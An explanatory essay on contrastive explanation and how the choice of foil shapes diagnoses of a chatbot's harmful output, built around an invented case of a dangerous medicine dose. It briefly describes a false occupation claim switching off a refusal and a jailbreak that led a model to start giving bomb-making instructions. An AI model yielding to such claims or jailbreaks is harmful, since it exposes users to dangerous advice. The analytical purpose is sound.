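# Contrastive foils in explaining why a model produced a harmful output

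## Why one harmful output can have several correct explanations

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The event is the *fact*, and the alternative that someone compares it with is the *foil*. Philosophers developed the idea from the 1970s onwards, using examples such as famines, diseases and road accidents, but it also applies to the failures of language models. When a model produces something harmful, people who ask "why did it do that?" may have different foils in mind, so a correct answer for one of them can be useless to another.

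In an invented case, a woman who takes sleeping tablets every night has back pain, and she asks a chatbot how many of a common painkiller she can safely take with them. She mentions that she is a nurse. The chatbot replies that she can take up to eight a day. For someone on her sleeping tablets, the safe limit is two, and eight could kill her.

Suppose an investigator with full access to the model and its training establishes the following:

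- The developer trained the model to answer dosing questions from medical staff and to decline them from everyone else. The remark about nursing switched the refusal off.
- The text that the model learned from contained almost nothing about this pair of medicines, so the mention of sleeping tablets did nothing to lower the number.
- Eight is the daily limit on the painkiller's packet, for people who take nothing else. The training text repeated that limit thousands of times.

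All of these are causes of the answer. The remark about nursing explains why the chatbot gave a dose rather than declining. The gap in the training text does not, because a model that had learned nothing about the pair could still have sent her to a pharmacist, and its lack of knowledge would have been a further reason to do so.

If the question is instead why the chatbot said eight rather than two, the explanation is the missing material on the combination. The nursing remark doesn't explain this difference, since the chatbot could have told a nurse "two" as easily as "eight". The packet limit doesn't explain it either, since a model that had learned about the combination would have encountered the limit just as often and still said two.

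The packet limit explains why the chatbot said eight rather than twelve, which would also have been dangerous. The gap in the training text doesn't explain the difference, because it left both answers equally possible.

Real causes overlap more than these do. If the packet limit had been rarer in the training text, a few pages on the combination might have outweighed it, and then the packet limit would belong in the answer about the safe dose too.

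### Fact, foil and contrast class

The best-known illustration is a joke about the American bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. The story is apocryphal, according to the blog Evolving Thoughts. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used it to make what seems to be the first published case for contrastive explanation, according to Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His reply is true even though it answers a different question, so the same mistake is hard to spot in an incident report. Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is always a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it".

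People who ask why seldom say which alternative they have in mind, so listeners have to guess. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, found that listeners guess mainly by considering what else could have happened.

*The Pragmatics of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) gave the idea its usual form, starting from the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the questioner wonders why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but a bad one if the questioner wonders why he chose it rather than some other fruit. The full form of a why-question is therefore "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" P is the fact, and X is the *contrast class*, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. In the medicine case, P is "up to eight a day", and X might include two a day, twelve a day and a refusal, or only some of these.

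*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) gives a rough account in which explaining a fact means showing what picked it out from the possibilities in its contrast class. If nobody names a foil, Gijsbers reads "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?". This is the most demanding version of the question, because "not P" covers everything else that could have happened. For the chatbot, that includes the refusal, the safe dose, every other dangerous dose and a reply about the weather.

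Naming a foil makes explaining easier. If someone asks why the chatbot said eight rather than two, the explainer can take for granted that it was going to say one or the other. Gijsbers gives the example of a man who went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. A preference for contemporary plays can explain that choice without explaining why he went to the theatre at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives a similar example, in which warm air may explain why it is raining rather than snowing but not why it is raining rather than dry. In the medicine case, the gap in the training text likewise explains which number the chatbot gave, assuming it was going to give one.

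A foil can also be something that really happened, somewhere else or at another time. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, takes up an older example of a famine in India. A local peasant blames the drought. An official of the World Health Organization blames the government, which had failed to stock reserves of food. They need not disagree. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. The missing reserves may explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries. If the two swap answers, both can fail: the drought cannot explain why India starved rather than a neighbour that had a drought as well, and the missing reserves cannot explain why India starved rather than Egypt if Egypt had no reserves either. (Lipton's general rule for such cases, the difference condition, requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart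 in the history of the foil's not happening.)

Investigators of a chatbot often have a *comparison case*, a real instance in which the harm did not occur. For example, last month's version of the chatbot may have declined the same question. Investigators can then also ask why this version answered when the old one declined. The answer may be a change in training that they would not have found using any of the earlier foils.

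Choosing a convenient foil cannot make just any fact an explanation. Van Fraassen argues this using a road death described by the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Context selects among these causes, but only from factors that were relevant to the death. Likewise, if the chatbot would have answered in the same way without the remark about nursing, that remark cannot explain the answer, whichever foil we choose.

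Van Fraassen also argues that the four answers do not combine into one larger answer. The planner holds the car fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the mechanic holds the shrubbery fixed and imagines better brakes. A report can list all four causes, but a list alone leaves out what difference each change would have made, which is what most readers of an incident report want to learn.

### How a model arrives at an answer

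A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token it could produce next. The software then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If "eight", "two" and "twelve" were the only candidates, with logits of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

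Adding ten to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Researchers who measure a model's preference therefore usually use the logit difference between the fact and a foil. The answer also depends on a random draw. With the probabilities above, the model would answer "two" to the same question about a quarter of the time, so chance may be part of the reason it answered "eight" on a particular occasion.

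A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps, and different foils diverge from the actual reply at different steps. A refusal usually differs from an answer in the opening words. A reply with the safe dose differs from one with the dangerous dose only at the number, perhaps forty tokens later. An investigator who looks only at the number will probably learn little about why the model didn't refuse.

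The causes don't have to be at the step where the wording diverges, though. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes were active internally before it began the second line. In another experiment, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, and the model began to give instructions for making a bomb. It refused only after it had completed a grammatical sentence.

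Refusal is itself a behaviour that developers train into a model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT to learn a "refusal boundary", either complying fully or refusing outright depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the new training penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. When asked for the exact electrical values needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge, the older model o3 supplied them, while GPT-5 withheld them and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets.

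The phrase "rather than declining" is ambiguous. The chatbot in the medicine case could have refused flatly, or it could have warned that the two medicines interact, given no number and suggested a pharmacist. An explanation of why it didn't refuse flatly may not explain why it didn't give the warning.

Research on Claude provides evidence that the causes of a model answering at all can differ from the causes of its particular answer. Anthropic found a circuit that is on by default and makes Claude decline to answer for lack of information. When a question concerns someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal features associated with known names suppress that circuit and Claude answers. Claude declined when asked about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it fairly consistently answered that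 Batkin plays chess. Suppression of the circuit explains why Claude answered instead of declining, but not why it answered chess instead of tennis, which is the same distinction as in the medicine case. Refusals for lack of knowledge may work differently from refusals on grounds of danger, and Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

*Attribution* means dividing a score that the model computes, such as the logit of "eight", among the words of the prompt or the internal parts of the model. Each share estimates how much that word or part contributed.

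An attribution that ignores the foil may not answer the question being asked. Miller imagines a program that correctly labels a picture as a crow. A plain attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. This does little to explain why the program labelled the bird a crow rather than a magpie, since a magpie has a beak and feathers too. The useful difference is that a magpie has white colouring and the bird in the picture doesn't. In the medicine case, an attribution for "eight" alone might give most of the credit to the words "how many", which would have raised the score of "two" as well.

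More data will not single out one correct explanation of a harmful output. A developer who has a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can record every calculation behind an answer. But van Fraassen argued that even an omniscient being would have no explanation of an event without some particular interest in it, only the information needed to answer any why-question about it. A complete record of a model's calculations likewise provides information for answering why-questions, but does not by itself explain the output.

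### What each diagnosis would repair

The choice of explanation affects what the developer fixes. If the developer settles on the remark about nursing and retrains the model to disregard such claims, the woman will get a refusal, but hospital staff with legitimate access to dosing answers through the same model will still get "eight".

Suppose instead that the developer adds good material on the two medicines. The model then outputs "two" both for nurses and for people who only claim to be nurses. It also keeps answering both groups about other pairs of medicines, including pairs it has learned nothing about. A developer who focused on the packet limit and removed it from the training text might get a model that outputs "twelve". These fixes have different effects, even though each diagnosis behind them was correct for its own foil.

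Refusing all questions about combining medicines would block every dangerous number for this prompt, but it would also turn away everyone who could have had a safe and useful answer. Yuan and colleagues also warn that safety training centred on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. Refusing does not change the number the model would otherwise give, so a user whose wording doesn't trigger the refusal still gets "eight".

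## What makes something a cause relative to a foil

Few people would dispute that the nursing remark, and not the gap in the chatbot's training text, explains why it gave a dose rather than declining. It is harder to state a rule that fits both this case and others. Philosophers have proposed several since the 1980s, but all of them have had problems with simple examples.

### From Temple to Lipton

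The philosopher Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that a foil changes very little. According to Miller, Temple took "why P rather than Q?" to mean "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer fact. The chatbot could give only one answer, so on this view anything that explains why it said eight also explains why it said eight rather than two.

Lipton objects that, on Temple's reading, one explanation would serve for every foil. Suppose Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude. Johnson and Williams run unusually well in thin air, but Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it can't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams. Temple's reading can't capture this difference because, if only one runner can win, "Johnson won and Christie did not" and "Johnson won and Williams did not" are both equivalent to "Johnson won".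 Sober makes this objection in general form in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*.

Temple's reading also works poorly when the fact and the foil could both have happened. Lipton's example is paresis, which develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones, so explaining why Smith got ill doesn't explain why Jones stayed healthy. Yet we can explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis.

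David Lewis proposed a stricter test in 1986. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened instead. Lewis's example was his own visit to Monash University in Melbourne in 1979, when he might have gone to Oxford instead. Monash had invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, so it helps explain the choice. He also went partly to see good friends at Monash, but he had good friends at Oxford too. Wanting to see friends would equally have been a cause of going to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he chose Monash.

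The test gives the wrong result if Oxford also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still passes, because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash. Smith's syphilis also passes even if Jones had syphilis, because Smith's infection could not have given Jones paresis. Lipton considers rewording the test to cover invitations in general, but finds that this version excludes too much. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the Monash invitation fails the reworded test even if Oxford never invited him.

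Lipton's difference condition requires a cause of the fact that has no actual counterpart in the case of the foil. The Monash invitation explains the choice of Monash over Oxford only if Oxford did not send one, and Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill only if Jones did not have syphilis.

The rule resembles the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference for discovering causes. An investigator compares two instances that share every possible cause except one. If the effect occurs only where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is a cause. Mill reasons from an effect to its cause and Lipton from a cause to the contrast it explains, but both look for an earlier difference between two cases.

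Lipton thinks a real second case is usually a substitute for the ideal comparison, which would be between Smith and Smith himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we look for someone as similar to Smith as possible. Investigators of a chatbot can get much closer to the ideal than a physician can, because they can run the same weights on the same question with the nursing remark deleted. Testing the effect of adding or removing pages of training text is harder, because it means training the model again.

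### What the difference condition leaves open

Lipton admits that the rule is too simple as it stands. It doesn't define what counts as a counterpart. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford. The rule also doesn't specify how broadly we may describe a cause.

It also works smoothly only when there are two real instances to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. Most questions about a chatbot's answer are like this, because there was only one conversation and the refusal that people wanted never happened. Sober makes a related point with a coin heavily biased towards heads. The bias explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails, even though heads and not-tails share a single history, so there is no event that one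 has and the other lacks.

Lipton also asks whether it is enough for the cause's counterpart to be missing, or whether the counterpart must also be something that would have caused the foil. The two cases usually differ in more than one way, and some differences may make the fact more likely while others make it less likely. For example, two versions of a chatbot may differ in their training text, safety training and instructions.

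The difference condition was framed for causes that are present in the history of the fact, but one cause in the medicine case is an absence. The training text lacked something. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, ask why some absences explain things and others don't. If the milk went off because Clover failed to put it back in the fridge, why not also because the Queen failed to? The milk would have stayed fresh if either had done it. They answer that the why-question, asked in a particular context, determines which absences are candidates, but they think contrastive accounts need a significant adjustment to accommodate absences at all.

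Stating an alternative to the cause as well as to the effect can make absences less mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes adding a contrast to the effect (C causes E rather than E\*), to the cause (C rather than C\* causes E), or to both (C rather than C\* causes E rather than E\*). Jonathan Schaffer defended the last version in 2005. On that account, a training text with almost nothing on the combination, rather than one with several good pages on it, caused the chatbot to say eight rather than two.

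Stating C\* can also prevent mistakes about causes that are present. The nursing remark, rather than no remark about the woman's job, caused the chatbot to give a dose rather than refuse. If she had written that she was a pharmacist, the chatbot would also have given a dose, because it answers all medical staff. So making the nursing remark rather than a pharmacy remark made no difference to whether it refused.

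A report that names several alternatives at once can be hard to judge. In *Causation and contrast classes*, Northcott (2008) allows sets of alternatives to both the cause and the effect, and concludes that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. "The nursing remark, rather than no remark or a pharmacy remark" looks like a mixed case, since only one of those alternatives would have led to a refusal. Splitting the claim in two, with one alternative in each, resolves this.

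### The medicine case as a causal model

Miller turns the difference condition into a formal definition using a structural model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. We can test what happens by setting a variable to a new value and recalculating the rest. The medicine case needs three variables besides the output:

- **D** is 1 if the wording hides the danger from the chatbot's safety training, and 0 if it doesn't. The nursing remark made it 1.
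- **M** is 1 if the chatbot has a false dosage fact for the two medicines together, and 0 if it has the right one. The gap in the training text made it 1.
- **V** is the wrong dose that the chatbot gives if it has the false fact. The packet limit made it eight.

If D = 0, the chatbot refuses. If D = 1 and M = 0, it gives the safe dose, two. If D = 1 and M = 1, it gives the wrong dose V. Changing one variable at a time has these results:

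| Change | Output | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| None (D = 1, M = 1, V = 8) | "eight" | Yes |
| D set to 0 | refusal | No |
| M set to 0 | "two" | No |
| V set to 12 | "twelve" | Yes |

D and M are both *but-for causes* of the harm, meaning that removing either one would have prevented it. V is a but-for cause of the exact words but not of the harm, because "twelve" is dangerous too. If someone asks only what caused the harm, the table gives no basis for choosing between D and M.

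Miller's definition separates them. It builds on an account of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They count a set of facts as an actual cause of an event if changing those facts would have prevented it, perhaps with some other facts held as they were, and if no smaller set would do. A contrastive cause is then a factor together with two values, the one it had and one it might have had. It must meet five conditions:

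- **CC1.** At its actual value, the factor is a cause of the fact, or part of one.
- **CC2.** The foil did not occur.
- **CC3.** In some altered version of the situation, the factor at its other value would be a cause of the foil, or part of one.
- **CC4.** The two values are different. This is Lipton's difference condition.
- **CC5.** The answer is as full as it can be. If several factors belong together in one answer, it includes all of them.

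When the foil is a refusal, only D explains why the chatbot gave a harmful answer instead. D = 1 was a cause of "eight", and D = 0 would cause a refusal. M = 1 was also a cause of "eight", but it fails CC3. When D = 0, the chatbot refuses whatever dosage fact it has, so neither value of M is ever a cause of a refusal. V fails for the same reason.

With the safe dose as the foil, the altered situation has D = 1 and M = 0. D = 1 is a cause of "two" there, because the chatbot can't give any dose without getting past the refusal. But D was also 1 in the real case, so D = 1 fails CC4. V plays no part in producing "two", which leaves only M. With "twelve" as the foil, D and M must both be 1, as they were in the real case, and only V differs.

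Temple's and Lewis's rules give different results here. On Temple's reading, "eight and not a refusal" amounts to "eight", so D, M and V would all belong in the explanation for every foil. Lewis's test counts M as part of the explanation of why the chatbot didn't refuse, because the false dosage fact was a cause of "eight" and would not have been a cause of a refusal. An investigator who followed that test could correct the dosage fact expecting refusals, and get "two" instead. CC3 prevents this mistake by requiring the missing alternative to be something that would help to bring about the foil, which settles a question Lipton left open.

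These verdicts depend on the equations being right. Suppose a chatbot with the right facts about the two medicines would recognise the danger in the question and decline to answer, even with the nursing remark. Then setting M to 0 would produce a refusal, and M as well as D would explain why the chatbot didn't refuse. The transcript doesn't show which equations are right. To find out, someone has to change the chatbot's information and see what it does.

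Several factors may also have to change together. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of small creatures by their features. In its simplified scheme, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The stinger and the wings are therefore the contrastive causes of the label "bee" rather than "fly". If we change only the number of wings, the program outputs "unknown", and we have to change both features to get "fly".

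Miller offers a proof that switching all the contrastive causes to their other values always brings about the foil. This works for the bee and for the three foils above, but the proof seems to miss one kind of case. Suppose the woman had not mentioned nursing, so that D = 0 and the chatbot refused, while M was still 1. Someone complains that it refused rather than giving the safe dose. M had no influence on the refusal, so it fails CC1, and D is the only one of the three variables that qualifies. But if the developer switches D to 1 while M is still 1, the chatbot says "eight". A team trying to make a chatbot less cautious could make this error, so it is worth testing whether the proposed change produces the foil.

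### From causes to explanations

Whether a cause is worth mentioning depends on the listener. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as something that would tell a particular listener what the cause was, so their definition takes account of what the listener already knows. Miller based a definition of contrastive explanation on their original 2005 definition, and a fault in the original carried over to Miller's.

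McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, use a forest fire to show the fault in Miller's definition. Lightning is enough to start the fire. A dropped match is enough only if someone has also spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine on the ground. She asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. Under Miller's definition, one correct answer is that someone dropped a match rather than nobody dropping one. Another is that nobody dropped a match rather than someone dropping one. McAreavey and Liu call this second answer seemingly nonsensical, since a match could only have helped the fire.

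The problem starts with the original rule for plain explanations, which requires an explanation to include something the listener was unsure of. The lightning was the cause, but she already knew about it, so it doesn't count as an explanation by itself. "Lightning struck and nobody dropped a match" does count, because she was unsure about the match. Miller's definition then allows the irrelevant half, that nobody dropped a match, to stand alone. In an incident report, a fault like this could make an irrelevant log entry part of the diagnosis merely because the reader hadn't seen it before.

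McAreavey and Liu offer two repairs. One uses Halpern's later definition, under which an explanation must include part of a real cause, be enough to bring about the fact in every situation the listener considers possible, and contain nothing superfluous, but need not tell the listener anything new. "Lightning rather than no lightning" now qualifies, and the absence of a match does not. The match still counts as an informative possible answer without any mention of the benzine, because the listener could infer the benzine.

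The philosopher Borner thinks this requires people to deduce too much, and proposed a definition that lets an explainer omit only what the listener is already certain of. McAreavey and Liu adopt this definition in their other repair. The benzine then becomes a possible answer alongside the match, and lightning still qualifies as an explanation of what the listener already knows.

McAreavey and Liu prove that Miller's original definition and both repairs follow the same pattern, as long as the fact and the foil can't both be true. The pattern starts with any definition of plain explanation. Under that definition, a contrastive explanation consists of factors that partly explain the fact and that, with different values, would partly explain the foil in some altered situation. It includes as many of these factors as possible. A contrastive definition can therefore be no better than the definition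 of plain explanation it builds on.

### Is all explanation contrastive?

The recipe builds contrastive explanations out of plain ones, and some philosophers think this is the wrong order. Van Fraassen and Garfinkel held that every explanation has a foil, stated or not. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews the replies of philosophers who disagree with them, including Temple, John Carroll, David-Hillel Ruben and Michael Strevens.

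Carroll, like Temple, reduces "P rather than Q" to "P and not Q". Shan objects with the example of the 2016 American election. Donald Trump's majority of the electoral votes may explain why he became president, but it doesn't satisfy someone who asks why he became president rather than Hillary Clinton, because that person wants to know why he won those votes and she didn't. Ruben asks for an explanation of P and of why P "eclipsed" Q, which roughly means that P prevented Q. This suits elections better than the case of Smith and Jones, where one man's illness didn't prevent the other's.

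Strevens argues against the claim that plain why-questions have hidden foils. If they all did, "why P?" would presumably mean "why P rather than not P?". But answering the second question requires explaining why not-P failed to happen, and answering the first doesn't. So they are different questions, and the plain one has no foil.

A contrastivist can reply that the hidden foil is usually more specific than not-P. "Not P" is an awkward foil in any case. Lavelle and colleagues imagine a flagpole that is 12 metres high because the tallest tree at the timber merchant's was that height. This explains why the flagpole isn't taller, but not why it isn't shorter, and "rather than some other height" includes both possibilities. For such questions, Lipton suggested citing whatever is missing from the largest number of the rejected histories, which still leaves some alternatives unexplained.

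The reply doesn't work for every example. Shan cites Paul Markwick, who describes someone asking why a sample of copper burned green. The person may want to know what produces a green flame, without wondering why it wasn't red. A contrastivist can insist that the foil is the absence of a green flame, but that foil is just not-P, so Strevens's objection applies again.

Christopher Hitchcock's proposal is harder for contrastivists to reject. He holds that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why P, on the assumption that one or the other happened. Shan finds this the most promising of the reductions, but doubts that an explanation with this assumption built in is still non-contrastive. A contrastivist could accept Hitchcock's proposal and say that the assumption is itself the contrast.

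Gijsbers has since tried to reconcile the two camps by arguing that a contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation, which would answer every possible contrast. The medicine model fits this picture well, since D, M and V together explain "eight" and each foil selects one of them. Shan doubts that there are real examples of plain explanations, because nobody ever has a full explanation in Gijsbers's sense. Shan also doubts that a simple division into plain and contrastive explanations is much use, because real questions often contain more than one contrast, as in Schaffer's four-place form.

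Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, defends contrastivism without basing it on causes. He compares explaining to answering a reproach, as when someone tells his roommates why the dishes are dirty. Copernicus faced the reproach that the stars should have appeared to shift if the Earth moved, yet they seemed fixed. He answered that they were much further away than people had assumed. Khalifa defines a proper foil as something a person could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. This excludes questions such as why two and two make four rather than London being in Asia. Miller's five conditions have no such limit and allow any foil the causal model can produce.

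Investigators can diagnose the chatbot without settling the dispute, because both camps can accept the same equations and agree about what each change would do. They disagree over whether the list "D, M and V" counts as an explanation before anyone has named a foil.

### When the foil was also possible

In the medicine model, the three variables determine the output. A real chatbot's output also depends on the random sampling of tokens. Can the same causes explain why it said "eight" rather than "two" when either could have come up?

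Sober proposes that the causes cited in a contrastive explanation must have helped to produce the fact and to prevent the foil, and must make the fact more probable than the foil. For plain explanations, he agrees with Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey that a theory can explain an event even if it gives the event a low probability. The philosopher Carl Hempel had required a probability above one half. If two parents each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of B, their child has only a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies of A, but on Salmon and Jeffrey's view the parents' genes still explain that outcome when it occurs.

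A coin's fairness therefore can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Sober also considers an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green and the rest red. Suppose 1,000 random draws with replacement give 205 green balls and 795 red. The urn's make-up explains why each of the 795 was red rather than green. It doesn't explain why any of the 205 was green rather than red, though it does explain why they were green rather than purple.

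In the earlier chatbot example, the probability was 67 percent for "eight" and 24 percent for "two", so the causes of those probabilities can explain why the chatbot said "eight" rather than "two". If it had said "two", the same causes would not explain why it said that rather than "eight". Sober suggests measuring the strength of such an explanation by subtracting the foil's probability from that of the actual answer, which gives 0.43 here and would give 1 if the causes made the answer certain.

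Hitchcock's test is more permissive. Assume that either the fact E or the foil A occurred. A factor X is relevant if it changes the probability of E under that assumption:

Pr(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ Pr(E | E or A)

Sober objects that a factor can be relevant to an outcome without explaining it. The test counts any change in the probability, including a decrease. A coin's bias towards tails passes because it changes the chance of heads, but it would be odd to cite that bias to explain why the coin landed heads.

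The disagreement matters most for rare failures. Suppose that a phrase in a prompt raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and that the chatbot refuses the rest of the time. On Hitchcock's test, the phrase is relevant to why the chatbot gave a harmful answer rather than refusing, but on Sober's test it can't explain that contrast, because the chatbot was still 99 times as likely to refuse.

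In Sober's treatment of paresis, syphilis explains why a patient, rather than someone who never had syphilis, developed paresis. It doesn't explain why he developed paresis rather than escaping it, since most people with syphilis escape it. Similarly, the phrase can explain why the harm occurred in this conversation rather than in a similar one without the phrase, where it was a hundred times less likely. Investigators of a rare failure may therefore learn more by comparing the conversation with a similar one that lacked the suspected cause than by asking why the chatbot didn't refuse.

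The developer could also try to remove the element of chance. The software normally generates its random draws from a starting number called a seed. If the developer recorded the seed and can reproduce the run exactly, the seed and the probabilities together determine the answer, and on Sober's account they explain why the model gave that answer rather than any other. But each conversation then needs a separate explanation of its draws. Sober grants that such an explanation gains detail and loses generality, and changing the seed would not change the chance of harm in the next conversation.

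## Choosing the foil and writing it down

An incident usually reaches an investigator as a transcript and a complaint. Often neither names a foil, so the investigator has to supply one, and that choice largely determines which cause the investigator will blame. The investigator should first fix a description of the fact, then list the foils someone might have in mind, note whose question each would answer, choose one, and record the choice. All of this should happen before anyone tests a cause. Otherwise the investigator may already know which foil leads to blaming the user and which to blaming the developer, and could choose accordingly.

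### Describing the fact

Suppose the report on the medicine case describes the fact as "the chatbot gave a dangerous dose". "Twelve" can't be a foil, because it is a dangerous dose too, and Miller requires a fact and an imagined foil to be incompatible. If the description is "the chatbot gave a dose", "two" is ruled out as well. The only foils left are replies without a dose, and the gap in the training text can't explain why the chatbot gave one. An investigator who starts from the vaguest description therefore excludes that gap, one of the main causes, before listing any foils.

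Changing the description partway through also causes trouble. The packet limit explains why the number was eight. If the report later calls the same fact "a dangerous answer", readers may wrongly think the packet limit explains the danger. The safest course is to quote the chatbot's words and say separately why they were harmful. Here, the chatbot wrote "up to eight a day", and the limit for someone on these sleeping tablets is two.

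### Kinds of comparison

Miller uses a scheme from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish three contrasts. We can ask why an object has one property rather than another (a P-contrast), why one object has a property while a second has a different one (an O-contrast), or why the same object has different properties at different times (a T-contrast).

*Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* (Broadbent, 2009) adapts an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré in which two people ask different kinds of question about one event. A man has a stomach ache. His wife blames the parsnips he ate for dinner, and his doctor blames an ulcer. His wife wants to know why he has a stomach ache this evening when he had none yesterday, which is a T-contrast. His doctor wants to know why he is ill when other men eat parsnips without getting ill, which is an O-contrast.

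The chatbot's answer raises questions of all three kinds:

| Contrast | Question | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Another property | Why did it say eight rather than two? | The woman's doctor |
| Another property | Why did it give a dose rather than decline? | The developer's safety team |
| Another object | Why did it say eight when a rival chatbot said two? | A hospital choosing between them |
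| Another time | Why did it answer today when it declined last month? | The team that released the update |

An updated chatbot could count as the same object at a later time or as a different object. Listing what else changed between the two versions matters more than which label is used.

Sometimes the complaint is only that the chatbot went wrong where it normally doesn't. Miller describes an account by the philosopher Hesslow that fits this case. On this account, a lit cigarette explains why a barn burned down if the barn would not have burned without it, and if other barns would have burned had someone dropped a cigarette in them. Oxygen fails the second condition, since other barns contain oxygen and don't burn.

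The explanation depends on which cases count as normal. If they are other nurses' questions about medicines, which the chatbot answered safely, the unusual pair of medicines explains the difference, since those conversations also contained the nursing remark. If they are questions about the same pair from people who gave no occupation, which the chatbot refused to answer, the nursing remark explains it. A report that calls an output abnormal should therefore say which conversations it treats as normal.

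### What the person asking expected

In 2019 Miller surveyed more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that perhaps their most important finding was that explanations are contrastive. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, and the foil is what they expected instead. The explainer can therefore learn from the foil what the person doesn't know, which is a good reason to ask whoever complained what they thought the chatbot would say.

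It is hard to predict which foil a questioner has in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans made by planning software and collected 168 questions. They classed 89.9 percent as contrastive questions about a particular decision. In 75 of these, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, and in 35, why it used one action rather than another. For a chatbot, these correspond roughly to "why did it answer at all?" and "why did it give that answer?"

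An investigator who can't ask which foil the questioner has in mind has to guess. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people make this guess, using 15 short vignettes (three versions each of five scenarios). They had 200 participants in four groups of about 50. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

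The share of people who chose an alternative as the foil correlated at 0.82 with the share who said it could have happened instead. The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, a reader might expect Frank to do something, but after learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, a doctor might have expected the chatbot to decline, but after reading "eight" she might ask why it didn't say "two".

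These results are limited because participants chose from three ready-made foils. Their judgments of what could happen next also correlated at 0.86 with their judgments of what could have happened instead, so it is hard to separate the two.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, sampling 50 answers per vignette. Llama 3.1 70B's most frequent choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 vignettes. GPT-5.2's matched in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5 7B's in 5, which is about what you would expect from random guessing among three options. Newer models may do better, but anyone who asks a model to diagnose an incident can avoid the problem by stating the foil, as Besch and Gerstenberg advise.

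Readers of a finished explanation also supply foils. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, warned that a reader's foil may differ from the one an explanation of a model's decision addresses. They give the example of a company that hires someone with a relevant degree. The degree may help explain why the company hired her rather than not hiring her, but not why it chose her over another candidate with the same degree. In the medicine case, "the training text said almost nothing about this pair" will look like a bad explanation to a reader wondering why the chatbot didn't decline.

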